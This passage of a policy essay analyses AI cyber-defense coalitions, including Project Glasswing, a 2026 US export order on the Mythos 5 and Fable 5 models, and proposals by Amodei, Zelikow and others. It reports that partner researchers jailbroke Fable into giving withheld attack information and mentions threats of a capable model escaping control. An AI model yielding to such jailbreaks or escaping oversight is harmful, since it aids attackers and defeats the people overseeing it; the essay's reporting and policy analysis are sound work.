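Anthropic gave both universal and national reasons for Glasswing, and evidently wanted it to serve both purposes. It wrote that no one organization could solve the problem, that governments across the world had essential roles, and that an independent body might eventually be the best home for the work. But it also named China, Iran, North Korea and Russia as sources of state-sponsored attacks, and argued that the new capabilities made it more important for the United States and its allies to keep "a decisive lead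 in AI technology." Repairing the world's software doesn't require anyone to keep a lead, except perhaps until the repairs are finished.

### The expansion in June

By June 2 the first partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. That day, in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic announced that it was adding about 150 organizations based in more than 15 countries. Many worked in fields the first group had hardly covered, such as power, water, healthcare and communications.

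Anthropic stated two criteria. First, a successful attack on the organization's code had to be capable of causing a catastrophe. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of the new partners could affect more than 100 million people. Second, each organization had to meet security requirements before it got access, because anyone who stole the model could use it for attacks. Neither criterion was based on nationality, but Anthropic said the expansion followed several weeks of close work with its partners, the security industry, open-source maintainers and the US government, the only government it listed.

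A person familiar with the matter gave the Financial Times a list of countries: Canada, Australia, New Zealand, France, Germany, Italy, Switzerland, the Netherlands, Spain, Belgium, Sweden, India, Japan and South Korea. The new members included Samsung, the payments network Swift and the securities clearing house Euroclear. ENISA and NATO also got access. Banks, regulators and governments outside the United States had been lobbying for access or briefings since April, and EU officials had traveled to San Francisco the week before to discuss joining. Anthropic told IDM that it was not disclosing the countries or organizations, so outsiders can't check how it applied its criteria or whom it turned down.

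In one refusal that became public, Anthropic staff turned down a representative of a Chinese think tank who pressed them for access to Mythos at a closed meeting in Singapore that spring. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, was hosting the meeting as a Track 2 dialogue, a type of unofficial conversation that often prepares for talks between governments. The New York Times broke the story, and other outlets summarized it, including Telecomlive in *‘Chinese request’ to Anthropic for the AI model that has scared banks*. US officials told the Times that Beijing had almost certainly approved the request, and members of the White House's National Security Council were alarmed when they heard of it.

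The refusal is weaker evidence of a political test than it looks, because a think tank maintains no software that 100 million people depend on and would probably have failed Anthropic's published criteria wherever it came from. Anthropic's response to a request from a Chinese bank or phone maker would have been better evidence, but the company had largely decided that in advance. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Clamps Down on AI Services for Chinese-Owned Firms* (2025) reported that in September 2025 Anthropic barred companies with majority owners from countries such as China from its services, including their operations abroad. Anthropic said that subsidiaries abroad could use its technology to advance military applications.

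### The order of June 12

On June 9, a week after the expansion, Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Claude Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in hacking. Claude Mythos 5 was the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, and only a small number of Glasswing partners could use it.

Three days later, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes an order to suspend all access to both models by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. The order made no exception for allies, so it would have cut off a British engineer at Anthropic's American offices as well as a hospital in Canada. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched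 both models off for everyone, including Americans.

The findings that triggered the order came from Amazon, a Glasswing partner that is also a major investor in Anthropic and supplies much of its compute. Amazon researchers had used a series of prompts to get information about cyberattacks that Fable was supposed to withhold. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised this with senior officials the day before the order, according to media reports summarized by Fortune (2026). It is unclear whether Amazon ran the tests on its own initiative. An unnamed source told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model.

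The government says it acted as a last resort. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), by the law professor Alan Rozenshtein, sets out the account of David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI. Sacks said that a trusted partner had demonstrated a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards, serious enough to make a cyberweapon work. He said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. Jacob Helberg, the undersecretary of state for economic affairs, later said the curbs were meant to keep infrastructure safe (Seth, *Anthropic, China and why Pax Silica architect thinks the US can keep*, 2026).

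According to AInauten's summary of a Semafor report, fear among White House officials that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos helped bring about the order. The White House did not confirm this, and Anthropic said that nobody had raised China in its discussions with the government about the controls.

If the jailbreak was as serious as Sacks said, the speed of the order is easy to defend. Hundreds of millions of people could use Fable, and a government that knew it could be turned into a weapon would be reckless to wait for a new law. But Anthropic said the jailbreak essentially consisted of asking Fable to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws, and that this turned up a few simple vulnerabilities that were already known. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic reported that less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable had also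 shown how to exploit a flaw, but every other model Anthropic tested could do the same, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese developer Moonshot.

Anthropic had a large financial stake in this conclusion. But its claim is specific enough for the government or Amazon to test, and the government's public statements about the jailbreak were much less detailed. If Anthropic is right about Kimi, the order denied foreigners help they could still get from a Chinese model.

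Security experts objected that the order took a tool away from the people who most needed it. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, organized an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. Early signatories included a security researcher at Nvidia and Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026). Within days nearly 150 people had signed, Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reported, and Stamos said the government had set a precedent that American models "can't do defensive security research." The signatories described themselves in the *Open Letter on Transparent AI Cyber Protections* as executives and technical leaders from the United States and its allies. They accepted that AI made it much easier to find and exploit flaws, and asked for an open, scientific way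 to assess the risk.

Some suspected that the new order came from a grudge against Anthropic. The Pentagon had already blacklisted the company, and Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to do so. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other companies' models with similar abilities, which is hard to reconcile with a purely technical concern. However, an official said the administration had first tried to get Anthropic to pause the release, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*.

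### Is answering a foreigner's question an export?

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells a company that it now needs a license for certain exports. These letters normally concern particular customers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that Commerce has often used them to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to specific buyers in China. This letter covered every foreigner in the world, which was unprecedented.

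The letter rested on two legal grounds, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first is a power to set interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The second is a power to require licenses where an item might reach military intelligence services in countries of concern, including China and Russia. The firm thought the models' hacking abilities gave the second ground a factual basis. But the risk that Russian intelligence might get hold of a model is an odd reason to require licenses for civilians in countries such as Belgium.

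Both grounds also require an export. US law counts the release of controlled technology to a foreigner on American soil as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. Whether using an AI model involves such a release depends on what the technology is taken to be:

- **The weights.** These are the billions of numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can run a copy. Rozenshtein considers them the clearest fit for export law. But they never leave Anthropic's servers when a customer asks a question, so a control on weights would mainly affect the company's foreign employees.
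- **The answers.** Export rules cover information necessary to develop or use controlled items, including tools for cyberattacks, and some of a model's answers might qualify. The letter, however, named whole models and not particular answers.
- **Access itself.** This is the broadest theory and the one the order needed. It is also the weakest. Commerce advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely over the cloud is not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend controls to remote access, which would hardly have been necessary if Commerce already had the power.

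Commerce's best reply is probably to point to distillation, in which a developer asks a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. If enough answers let a rival copy the technology, selling them starts to resemble transferring it. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* offers a good counterexample. Programmers can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, but the deemed export rules exempt that version anyway. The rules therefore haven't treated something as a release just because someone could laboriously extract the technology from it.

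Legion LegalTech, a software company with employees in Canada, sued on June 23 to overturn the order. Commerce withdrew the controls a week later, so the courts may never need to rule on it. For members of a coalition, the speed of compliance probably matters more than any ruling. Anthropic turned the models off within hours, even though it disagreed with the order publicly and in detail.

### How access came back

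The government restored access to American organizations first. On June 26 it exempted "certain trusted partners" from the license requirement for Mythos 5, along with those partners' foreign employees and Anthropic's own. Anthropic described the approved group as US organizations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Commerce lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable on June 30, and Fable returned worldwide on July 1. Anthropic was still working with the government then to restore Mythos 5 to the other Glasswing partners, including the international ones.

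Fable came back with a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also refused more harmless programming requests. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, advance copies of its threat reports, and a significant amount of compute for government testing and research. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited reduced "diversion risks" as the reason for withdrawing the export restrictions, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. He also wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests, applying AI researchers' term to a country, as Fortune (2026) reported.

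The staged return weakens an otherwise persuasive defense of the order. A commentary from the privacy association IAPP argued that officials used export law to address a safety problem because no other tool was ready, and targeted foreigners only by accident. It pointed out that the models became unavailable in the United States just as they did in France and Japan. That explanation fits the rushed events of June 12. By June 26, however, officials had spent two weeks in a position to decide who should get Mythos 5 back, and they could have approved a German power company as well as an American one.

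### OpenAI's program and the membership by late 2026

Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that OpenAI had been vetting security researchers and organizations to decide who could use its more capable models for cyber defense, while organizations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for a place in Glasswing. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which had abilities similar to those of Mythos, went to a larger group of trusted partners. A defender turned away by one company could therefore try the other, but both companies are American, so this offered no protection against the US government.

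The two programs also left out many of the same organizations. An analysis in Just Security warned about schools, hospitals and utilities, in the United States and abroad, that cannot afford modern defenses or run old systems for which no fixes exist. They might have to move to services run by a few large companies with early access to the best models, which could make them safer but also more dependent on those companies.

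Anthropic has since widened access a good deal. In August it began letting business customers scan their own code with Mythos 5 through a separate product, according to *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). These customers receive a list of flaws and suggested fixes but cannot give the model their own instructions, which makes misuse much harder. Anthropic also set up a $35 million fund of credits for securing open-source software. Some of its help is limited to the United States, such as a program worth up to $15 million for state, local, tribal and territorial governments, described in StateScoop's *Anthropic launches $15M cyber defense program*.

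On October 6, Anthropic merged Glasswing into a larger system with three levels of access, described in *Cyber Verification Program*. All three levels include Anthropic's most capable models, and the safeguards are looser at the higher levels.

| Level | Meant for | Who can apply | Users allowed | Time for review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Security teams, infrastructure operators, open-source maintainers, independent researchers | Organizations and individuals | No default limit | Target of two days |
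| Red Team Access | Teams that test defenses by attacking them | Organizations | Up to 75 | Target of two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Teams that test critical systems such as power grids and bank transfers | Organizations | Up to 25 | No target; Anthropic reviews each case with the US government |

Existing Glasswing members moved to Specialized Access and did not need new approval for current models. Access was initially by invitation to about 50 organizations, but an independent researcher could now apply with a passport and a paid subscription. Only the top level was still limited to a small group, and the US government now helped choose its members.

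### Did membership follow need or alignment?

By the first section's definition, a coalition looks like a bloc if it admits members because of whose allies they are. Technical need explains much of Glasswing's membership. Swift, Samsung and the Linux Foundation are sensible choices for anyone who wants to protect as many people as possible. The list would also be different if membership depended on geopolitical alignment alone. The Financial Times' list includes Switzerland, which is neutral, and India, which is not a treaty ally of the United States. It does not include Poland, a NATO member, though it may be incomplete.

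Anthropic seems to have chosen members by need, but only among organizations in acceptable countries. A successful attack on WeChat, the Chinese messaging app with more than a billion users, or on China's largest banks would easily pass the test of harming 100 million people. Yet no Chinese organization appears among the known members, and Anthropic's 2025 rule would have excluded the privately owned ones regardless of what an attack on them might do. NATO's admission fits this pattern. An attack on its networks could be catastrophic, but so could an attack on Russia's or China's military networks, and nobody expected Anthropic to help secure those.

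There is a legitimate security reason for such a filter, because Mythos can write attacks as well as find flaws, and a Chinese company might have to hand its access to the state. In an October version of its *Cyber Verification Program* page, Anthropic said it considers an applicant's legal and regulatory environment, the risk of diversion and the risk that somebody could compel access. These criteria are better than a list of enemies, because a country could in principle satisfy them by changing its laws. But Anthropic does not apply them evenly. It has promised the US government early access to its models and had to obey when the Commerce Department told it whom to serve, so the objection is evidently to access by particular governments.

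By the first criterion, Glasswing is partly a bloc. But its benefits reach beyond its members, since a fix for Linux also protects people in Shanghai. A Chinese company gets this protection later than the members do and has no say in which software they examine first.

### Could one state cut off the rest?

The evidence on this mark is much clearer. The US government used one letter to withdraw a model from every foreign member, without asking any of them, and then decided who would get it back first. NATO and ENISA, which had joined ten days earlier, had no formal part in the decision.

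The power has limits. The order covered only Fable 5 and Mythos 5, so partners could presumably keep working with Mythos Preview. Washington also can't recall a fix that somebody has already installed, or switch off a Chinese model that users have downloaded. The controls lasted 18 days, and a long ban would have hurt the United States itself. Rozenshtein noted that it could shake confidence in the whole American AI industry, and critics at the think tank CEPA complained that the controls had angered Europeans while Chinese competitors gained ground.

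Those consequences make another blanket order less likely, but the government can still use its influence more selectively. On the day the government readmitted the first American partners to Mythos 5, another AI developer released new models to a small group first, at the government's request, and told the government who was in the group. Since October, foreign organizations that want Anthropic's highest level of access have had to pass a review that includes the US government. An ally can lose access in an emergency, but it can also be denied access from the start, which would attract much less attention.

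### A shared model, not shared compute

Glasswing's members share access to a model and some of what they learn from it, but they have not pooled their chips. Joining did not require the hyperscalers among them to interrupt service to any paying customer or to defend another member under attack. The $100 million in credits is less than 1 percent of the maximum Anthropic agreed to pay xAI for one year of computing capacity. The June dispute did lead to a promise of compute, but it was made to the US government, for testing and research.

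Most Glasswing members scan their own code, so they are friendly in the sense that they are willing to defend themselves. Glasswing therefore provides no evidence on whether the owners of most compute would commit it to a common defense. Barak's January argument depends on that commitment if the attacker is strong.

Compute may not be what defenders run short of first. Anthropic reported in June that the bottleneck had become checking the flaws Mythos found, telling the right people about them and getting fixes installed. More chips would find more flaws, but attackers can still exploit a flaw that defenders have found and not yet fixed. AI can write many of the fixes, but someone still has to install them at a water company that may have one computer technician and no contact with Anthropic. That work depends more on trust between organizations than on anyone's share of the world's compute.

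## Do the coalitions now proposed exclude a rival by design?

The criteria Anthropic published for Glasswing in June 2026 mention no country. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has been much more open about whom a larger coalition should leave out, and other people and governments have proposed their own coalitions. The proposals differ most on China. Amodei would deny it chips, another plan would invite it into an outer circle, and some of the founding documents never mention it.

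### Amodei's coalition of democracies

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), Amodei proposed an "entente" of democracies that would gain a clear lead in powerful AI, even if only temporarily. Members would secure their supply chain, scale up AI quickly, and block or delay their adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. The coalition would use AI to gain military superiority and put pressure on other countries, while offering a share of AI's benefits to those that supported its strategy of promoting democracy. As more countries accepted, he expected the worst adversaries to become so isolated that they would be better off taking the same offer and agreeing to "give up competing with democracies." *The Hopium Wars*, a hostile reply by the MIT physicist Max Tegmark, also from October 2024, quotes the plan at length.

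That condition makes the entente a bloc, because a government that kept its AI safe and attacked nobody would still be excluded until it stopped being a rival.

Amodei set out a fuller version in his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Members would share chips and chipmaking equipment freely with one another and work together to deny them to adversaries. He wants the United States to expand and tighten its controls on sales to China, and its allies to match them. Members would also coordinate their AI safety rules and track terrorists who try to build biological weapons with AI. They would defend one another against their adversaries' AI by producing enough AI-driven cyberdefense, drones and classified compute, and by sharing intelligence.

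This comes closer to a joint defense than anything in Glasswing. But each state would keep full authority over its own affairs, so no one could commit another member's chips in an emergency. Amodei gives no figure for how much compute members should set aside.

The 2026 version is easier to join. Democracies that already share the coalition's ideology would join first, then less aligned countries willing to meet its standards, and ideally the whole world. Members would have to reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards like those Amodei recommends for the United States, which include banning the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons and ending bulk purchases of Americans' data for surveillance. He was still urging Washington to adopt these safeguards, so the United States, the coalition's likely leader, would not yet have met the requirements for membership.

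Because the test is one of conduct, China could in principle qualify by changing what it does with AI. But that would include changing how the Communist Party watches and controls the population, and Beijing would probably see little difference between doing so and changing sides.

### A small circle inside larger ones

In *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts*, Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues (2024) separate the most sensitive work from everything else. Their coauthors are Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Jason Matheny, who was then running the research institute RAND. They want governments to prepare for the worst people and governments using the most advanced AI, and for a highly capable model escaping control.

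An inner circle would assess these threats and develop countermeasures. Its members might have to build dangerous models on purpose, much as vaccine researchers work with dangerous germs. Zelikow and colleagues would start with the American and British AI safety institutes, which were already testing models together, and add others. (The British one is now the AI Security Institute, the early Glasswing member.) They advise against automatically admitting Canada, Australia and New Zealand, the other members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, because they want a coalition of the "ready, willing, and able" in which even close allies have to contribute something useful.

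A wider group would consist of countries that supply AI compute. Outside China, according to the paper, the United States, Japan, Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and Israel dominate the hardware supply chain. In one version, which the paper considers without endorsing, the leading AI countries would share the benefits of safe AI with states that accept safeguards on their own AI, and might enforce the deal with export controls. China would be welcome in the suppliers' group if it created its own safety institute. The model is the Nuclear Suppliers Group, where allies that plan their nuclear defense together also sit with other countries. China has belonged to that group since 2004, so there is a precedent for including a rival. Scientific exchange would continue with all countries, including through the international report on AI safety, in which China already takes part.

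The plan also has a way to turn neutral compute into defensive compute, which the other proposals lack. The Defense Production Act lets the US president claim priority on goods needed for national defense. Zelikow and colleagues write that the president could use it to commandeer chips from Nvidia, or to pool the compute of several companies. Only the US government has this power, so if British hospitals were under attack, the British government would have to ask the US to use it.

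The paper also warned that the habits of national security work, and laws such as the arms export rules, "are bound to obstruct multinational coalition work." Eighteen months later, the order of June 2026 cut off foreigners inside Anthropic as well as its foreign partners.

### Lunch at Évian

On June 17, 2026, five days after that order, the G7 leaders had lunch with about a dozen technology executives in Évian, France. The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* reports that Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for a coalition led by the United States to shape international rules and standards for AI. The account comes from unnamed people familiar with the discussions who spoke to CNBC. One of them said Amodei wanted the countries to cooperate on structured access to frontier models, on the risks of AI in hacking and bioterrorism,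 and on a trade in chips and critical components that excludes China. The Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, reportedly agreed that the United States could lead.

The account attributes the idea of excluding China from the chip trade to Amodei alone. Hassabis asked for "a U.S.-led standards body" that would work closely with "the international democratic community," according to Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026). Such a body could start with friendly countries and admit rivals later. Brookings offers as a model the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 created in 1989 to set standards against money laundering and which China joined in 2007.

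OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed an international forum to set "globally accepted standards for testing," analyze capabilities and risks impartially, and give countries a place to cooperate. As OpenAI summarizes it, the forum would exclude no country and give nobody control over anyone else's chips. An American could still chair it. OpenAI's head of global affairs said other leaders in the room accepted that the United States could play the lead role on standards.

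The host, French President Emmanuel Macron, wanted access to the leading American models. Bitter (2026), in *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7*, writes that he expected progress within weeks on opening them to more countries, and that one reported initiative was a US-led coalition with a "trusted partner" program. Such a coalition would help France but give it no control, since the Americans would presumably choose the partners. The European governments seem to have understood this. Bitter finds that the other G7 members are spending heavily to depend less on American AI even while they cooperate with Washington. Chief executives of AI companies from every G7 country, and one from India, attended the session.

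The lunch produced no binding commitments, but at the summit the leaders agreed to share data and impartial evaluations of AI models and to use common standards for assessing them. They also agreed to rely on the G7's cyber expert group to improve information sharing, and encouraged their cybersecurity agencies to talk more. These promises are modest, but existing bodies can carry them out, and a joint defense needs the warnings and test results they cover. In mid-July, Bitter could still cite only reports of the trusted partner program. By then the Commerce Department had lifted its order and Fable was back worldwide, so Macron had regained some access without a coalition.

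### Pax Silica

The US State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure the supply chains behind AI, and its declaration already has signatories. In the declaration, which is attached to the Japanese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Japan-U.S. Joint Statement on the Eve of the Pax Silica Summit* (2025), they promise to work together on minerals, energy, chips, data centers and AI models, to reduce "excessive dependencies," and to try to give "trusted partners" access to the whole range of AI technology.

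The declaration does not name China, but its signatories complain of "non-market practices," overcapacity and dumping, which are the usual Western complaints about Chinese industry. According to The Tribune, the State Department insisted that the partnership "is not about isolating others." But the Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed* (2026) describes it as an attempt to build a coalition that can compete with China, and Focus Taiwan (2026) lists China among the dependencies that members are to reduce.

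Seven countries signed the Pax Silica declaration at the start: the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. By August 2026 it had 25 signatories, and 35 countries had signed a separate statement on the opportunities of AI (Kertai, *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution*, 2026). The European Union joined in June (European Commission, *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026). The members also include India, Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and Kazakhstan (The National, *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint*, 2026). Several of these would struggle to enter a coalition of democracies, and Kazakhstan is in a military alliance with Russia. Canada, whose prime minister endorsed American leadership at Évian, was not a member when Bean reviewed the initiative after its June summit (*The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*).

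According to Bean, Taiwan also takes part in Pax Silica, which would then include all six places that Zelikow and colleagues named as dominating AI hardware. The United States has gathered the members for something like their suppliers' group, but without the invitation to China.

Pax Silica has little to do with cyber defense. The signatories consider it important to cooperate in protecting "sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure from undue access, influence, or control," and they want to build trusted networks and data centers. They make no arrangement for sharing warnings or fixes, or for helping a member under attack. At the June summit, Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge, brought up cybersecurity only to explain that the United States had been careful about releasing its most advanced models because it wanted to keep "friends and partners around the world" from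 being attacked.

The declaration is nonbinding, and Bean describes a hub-and-spoke arrangement in which the United States makes separate agreements with each partner. Bean found few tangible results so far. One project, Pax Pass, would speed trusted shipments through Panama and verify cargo, and Bean suggests that its tracking data could help enforce export controls on chips. By early December 2026, the United States and nine partners had signed a further text, the San Francisco Declaration, and a $250 million fund had been proposed, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026).

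### The Trusted Tech Alliance

The Trusted Tech Alliance is a group of companies. Microsoft and the Swedish network maker Ericsson led 15 firms in launching it on February 13, 2026. Its members include Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Anthropic, SAP of Germany, NTT of Japan, Jio of India and Cassava, a technology company that operates mainly in Africa. The later member list in EME Outlook's *Explained* includes ASML, which makes chipmaking machines.

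If any government prompted the Trusted Tech Alliance, it was probably the US government. The Star's *Microsoft, Ericsson lead global tech alliance for digital trust* (2026) describes the alliance as a response to worries in Europe and Asia about where companies store data, worries that had grown as the United States became more isolationist. According to TechRadar's *Microsoft launches 'Trusted Tech Alliance' to try and restore some faith*, the members promise good governance, secure development with independent assessment, oversight of their suppliers' security, an open digital ecosystem, and respect for the rule of law and data protection. The group's launch statement, AAP's *Global Technology Leaders Launch Trusted Tech Alliance*, says these practices are meant to make technology trustworthy "regardless of where it is built or deployed."

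On paper, then, a Chinese company could apply, though none was among the founders. Ericsson and Nokia compete with Huawei for network contracts, so they have a commercial interest in who counts as trusted. The principles cover the security of each member's own products but not common defense or shared compute, although three of the five hyperscalers are members. The principles also give foreign customers little protection from the US government, since respect for the rule of law required Anthropic to obey the June order.

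### Reasons to keep a rival out

The best reason to exclude a rival is secrecy. A list of unfixed flaws is also a list of ways to attack, and Glasswing's members found flaws much faster than anyone could fix them. A rival inside the coalition could give that list to its hackers, and it would also learn how the defenders work. The inner circle that Zelikow and colleagues propose would handle models "specifically designed, trained, and tested for their capacity to do terrible harm," which no government would want to show an adversary.

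That argument is convincing for the inner circle but justifies little exclusion beyond it. Keeping a flaw secret is no longer useful once affected users have installed the fix, so members can then share it with a rival. They can also share test methods or reports of a rogue AI's movements without giving the rival a means of attack. Any member with its own hacking agency, including the United States, could also misuse the list of flaws.

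A second argument is about chips. Amodei credits American export controls with much of the US lead in AI. In a post with two scenarios for 2028, Anthropic argues that tighter controls would protect America's compute advantage and let democracies set the rules, while loopholes would let Chinese companies catch up. It adds that successful safety talks with China are most likely if America keeps its lead.

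Controls can preserve an American majority, but the compute-majority argument requires a majority held by responsible actors. Suppose criminals and rogue AIs hold 1 percent of the world's compute and ordinary Chinese businesses hold 10 percent. If controls moved all of that 10 percent to American businesses, the attackers would still have 1 percent and everyone else 99. That transfer would help the defense only if chips in Chinese hands are more likely than chips in American hands to end up running hostile or runaway AI. They may be, but the evidence would have to come from how Chinese companies and officials handle AI, not from a count of chips.

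There is also a practical case for starting with friendly countries. Zelikow and colleagues find the record of universal controls discouraging, citing the Biological Weapons Convention among other examples, and note that the United States and the Soviet Union took 18 years to reach their first nuclear agreement. AI is moving too fast for that. Ryan (2026), in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, concedes part of this point, noting that in 2001 the United States walked away from ten years of talks on inspecting for biological weapons. But Ryan concludes that governments should start designing such inspections early, and adds that the nuclear age produced both alliances and institutions that included rivals. The two can coexist, and Zelikow and colleagues' plan includes both. Amodei's essay includes the alliance but leaves an institution that includes rivals for later.

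### How exclusion could backfire

Tegmark objects that the entente practically guarantees a Chinese race to match it, in which both sides cut corners on safety. He calls this a suicide race, in which winning brings no advantage, because he expects AI that matches people at nearly every task to arrive before anyone knows how to control it. He would have each country set safety standards for its own AI out of self-interest, allow whatever tools meet them, and hold back systems that nobody can control.

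Barak's argument assumes that alignment mostly works, and if it does, Tegmark's race would be an ordinary one. But haste makes alignment less likely to work. A coalition that wins its majority by racing could end up with most of the world's chips running AI it can't trust.

Amodei could reply that American and Chinese companies were already racing without an entente to provoke them. His 2026 essay also pairs the coalition with mandatory outside testing and a government power to block dangerous models. Both would slow the coalition's own companies. A reader commenting on Tegmark's essay suspected that the deeper disagreement is over which outcome to fear more, losing control of AI or permanent authoritarian rule. Someone who fears permanent authoritarian rule much more will accept a lot of racing to prevent it.

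Denying China chips also gives it a reason to make its own. In 2024, Zelikow and colleagues thought China's shortage of computing power was probably temporary. If Huawei makes up the shortfall, the coalition will lose its Chinese customers and its leverage. For now the effect looks small, because Huawei's output is still tiny next to Nvidia's, and the controls deny China far more chips than they have led it to make. The controls give the coalition time, and how much that helps the defense depends on whether members use it to fix software and strengthen vaccine production, as Barak recommends, or only to stay ahead of China.

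Amodei wants to make "the costs of remaining outside" clear to states that refuse to choose a side. Ryan answers that a rogue AI or an engineered disease would not stop at the coalition's borders, so its members need to see what is happening in the countries they have left out. But those countries have less reason to open their laboratories and networks under rules they had no part in writing.

Countries with close ties to Russia or China have joined Pax Silica, but it has required very little of them, so its growth does not refute this. Kazakhstan can sign a nonbinding declaration on supply chains and keep trading with both Russia and China. If membership meant giving up Chinese equipment or customers, fewer countries would probably join. Bean warns that even in its present form, the project will suffer if partners see no clear benefits.

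Anthropic's commercial interests also complicate Amodei's case. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai describes his policy essay as partly an attempt to strengthen Anthropic's market position. Chip controls hold back the company's Chinese competitors, and Anthropic sells no chips, so a ban on selling them does not directly hurt it. His arguments may still be right, but he is not a neutral judge of who should be left out.

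On the evidence so far, there is a good case for keeping rivals from learning about unfixed flaws or getting dangerous models, but the case for cutting off their chips is much more contestable. Amodei combines both measures, whereas Zelikow and colleagues show that a coalition can keep flaws and models from rivals without making a chip cutoff a condition of membership. The table shows whether each proposal has members exclude a named rival and whether companies would have to give up that rival's business.

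| Proposal | What members share | Who decides | Does it exclude a named rival? | Must companies choose a side? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's entente, 2024 | Supply chain, military strength, AI's benefits | Democracies | Unnamed "adversaries," until they stop competing | Yes, for chips and chipmaking equipment |
| Amodei's coalition, 2026 | Chips, cyberdefense, intelligence, safety rules | Each member state for itself | Yes, China, though it could qualify later | Yes, for chips and chipmaking equipment |
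| Zelikow and colleagues' inner circle | Threat assessments, countermeasures | The United States and Britain at first | In effect, since only chosen allies get in | No such rule |
| Zelikow and colleagues' suppliers' group | Safeguards, possibly AI's benefits | Supplier states | No, China may join | No such rule, though export controls could remain |
| Amodei at Évian | Model access, chips, work on AI threats | Led by the United States | Yes, China, from the chip trade | Yes, for chips and critical components |
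| Hassabis at Évian | Standards | Led by the United States, with other democracies | No, but it starts with democracies | No |
| Altman at Évian | Testing standards, analysis of risks | Not settled | No | No |
| Macron's wider access | Use of American models | Probably Washington and the companies | No, but only "trusted partners" benefit | No |
| Pax Silica | Supply-chain projects, investment | The United States, through separate deals | Not in the declaration, though China is the evident target | Only as far as national export controls require |
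| Trusted Tech Alliance | Principles for secure products | Member companies | No | No |

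## Does the argument survive when the attacker is a rival bloc?

Most people who propose AI coalitions are thinking of China, but Barak wrote his compute argument about much smaller attackers, such as criminals and North Korea. China has far more compute than any of them, a strong AI industry and large intelligence services. A majority of compute that easily contains a criminal gang might fail against China.

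### One majority against two attackers

Suppose the world has 100 units of AI compute. China holds 10, in line with Epoch AI's estimate, and everyone else is friendly and holds the other 90. Governments keep secret how much compute they put into attack and defense, so the percentages here are invented. If the friendly side puts 1 percent of its compute into defense, it has 0.9 units for defense and outmatches a criminal group with 0.01 units by 90 to 1.

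Now suppose China puts 10 percent of its compute into an attack. The attack then has 1 unit, and the defenders have only 0.9. To restore the 90-to-1 ratio, the defenders would have to commit all 90 of their units and give up every other use of AI.

The defenders may not need a ratio close to 90 to 1. That depends on *k*, the units of defense it takes to offset one unit of attack, and on who counts as friendly. A government that would help catch a ransomware gang may refuse to take sides against its largest trading partner. The last column therefore counts only the 72 units in the United States as friendly and treats all other countries as neutral.

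| | 90 friendly units | 72 friendly units |
|---|---|---|
| Defense at 1 percent of friendly compute | 0.9 units | 0.72 units |
| Ratio to a criminal group with 0.01 units | 90 to 1 | 72 to 1 |
| Ratio to a rival attacking with 1 unit | 0.9 to 1 | 0.72 to 1 |
| Share of friendly compute that offsets the rival if *k* is 1 | 1.1 percent | 1.4 percent |
| The same if *k* is 10 | 11 percent | 14 percent |
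| The same if *k* is 50 | 56 percent | 69 percent |
| Highest *k* the friends could offset with every chip they have | 90 | 72 |

If attack and defense are about equally hard, the majority can easily defend itself. If *k* is 10, the United States has to move 14 percent of its compute to defense, which is disruptive but possible in an emergency. If *k* is 50, most customers of American cloud companies lose service for as long as the rival keeps up the threat. If China attacked with all 10 of its units, the American defense would fail at any *k* above 7.2.

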